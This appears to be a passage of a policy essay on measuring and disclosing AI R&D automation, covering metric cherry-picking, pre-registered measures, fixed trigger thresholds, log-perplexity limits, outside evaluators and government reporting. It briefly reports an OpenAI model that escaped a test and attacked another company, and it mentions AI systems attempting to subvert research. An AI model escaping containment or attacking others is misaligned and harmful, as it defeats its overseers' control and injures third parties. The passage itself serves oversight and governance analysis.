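The main objection to reporting many separate measures is that a developer can pick whichever one suits it, which is the highest score for an advertisement but may be the lowest for a safety report. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, and each measure has a 2.5% chance of showing a convincing improvement by luck. The chance that at least one measure does so is 12% with five independent measures and 40% with twenty.

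A single index limits selective reporting if its formula is already public, because the developer has fewer choices to make when publishing results. But the developer can still choose the tests and weights that go into it. Developers can get the same benefit with separate measures by naming the measures, test versions, setups and number of attempts in advance, then publishing every listed result. Readers can then see whether any are missing. A developer could still choose easy or irrelevant measures, or fail to anticipate a new capability.

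Fixed trigger levels limit a developer's freedom to reinterpret a bad result. After an OpenAI model escaped a test and attacked another company in July 2026, experts disagreed about whether the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The definition includes finding exploits "of all severity levels", and one expert thought this might require more severe exploits than the model had used, according to Fortune (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

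Google uses "alert thresholds" to flag models that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may update the alert threshold. This can be reasonable, for example if the test was too easy. To prevent such updates from being used to avoid alerts, Google should publish the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

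A numerical trigger also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose the trigger is a 10% success rate on open-ended research. F's observed rate is 0%, but the 95% upper confidence limit after four failures is 53%, so F would be cleared under a policy that uses the observed rate but not under one that uses the upper limit. For a serious risk, the upper limit is the better choice because it gives developers a reason to run more tests instead of fewer.

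Pachocki has proposed triggers that would apply to every major developer. Companies would commit not to pass common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measures, until their ability to monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For *N* tokens, it is

−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p_i*

where *p_i* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main evaluation set, and a later model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics.

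Log-perplexity has serious gaps as a measure of AI R&D capability because it covers only pretraining. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were almost three years apart. A limit based on this measure alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, which came from reasoning and other post-training.

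Scores also depend on how a company splits text into tokens. Suppose the sum of −ln *p_i* over a passage is 100 for each of two models. If one model's tokeniser produces 125 tokens and the other's produces 100, their scores are 0.80 and 1.00, although they predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but models trained on different kinds of text would still be hard to compare. The proposal therefore depends on Pachocki's plan to use other measures as well.

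Even with good measures and triggers, someone needs to check that the developer tested properly. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that the system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity, but none for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the new edition, welcomes its stricter security standard but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

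Outside evaluators are useful only to the extent that they have access and are free to publish. Most of the strongest evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed in autumn 2026 was redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a short statement worth copying, which says that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

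Naming measures in advance is the easiest of these protections and prevents most cherry-picking. It can't reveal weak elicitation, so an outsider has to check for that by reading the logs or rerunning the tests. A decision as serious as halting development needs measures named in advance, an outside check, and a trigger level that the company can't change without announcing it.

### Proposals for disclosure in 2026

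The evidence on AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", as Toner and colleagues wrote in January 2026. OpenAI has since called for a requirement that AI laboratories track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. Its own November report covers research inputs (such as agents and staff time), how researchers use them, and how much the resulting models improve.

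Pachocki has also suggested that company safety frameworks may need to become mandatory standards, possibly involving third-party auditors, governments or international bodies, Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. Anthropic's position is milder. It says other laboratories could regularly publish measures comparable with its R&D Automation Index, but acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky, Business Today reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

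A reporting duty would be weaker without a standard method. OpenAI publishes the success rate of its agents, while Anthropic publishes the share of work that Claude leads. Both would count as indicators, but nobody could use them to compare the companies. A useful duty would specify a few common measures and the record that goes with each score, and let companies add other measures.

Google's existing commitment is much narrower. The company aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The information may include test results and plans to reduce the risk. By then, a government would have had no chance to follow the trend leading up to that point.

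Public reporting could reveal commercially sensitive data, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals. Their suggested measures include AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and how companies divide their compute. Totals would protect individual companies but could hide a sharp acceleration at one of them. If five companies were progressing at the same pace and one doubled its pace, the average would rise by only 20%. Governments would therefore need each company's figures, even if the public saw only the total.
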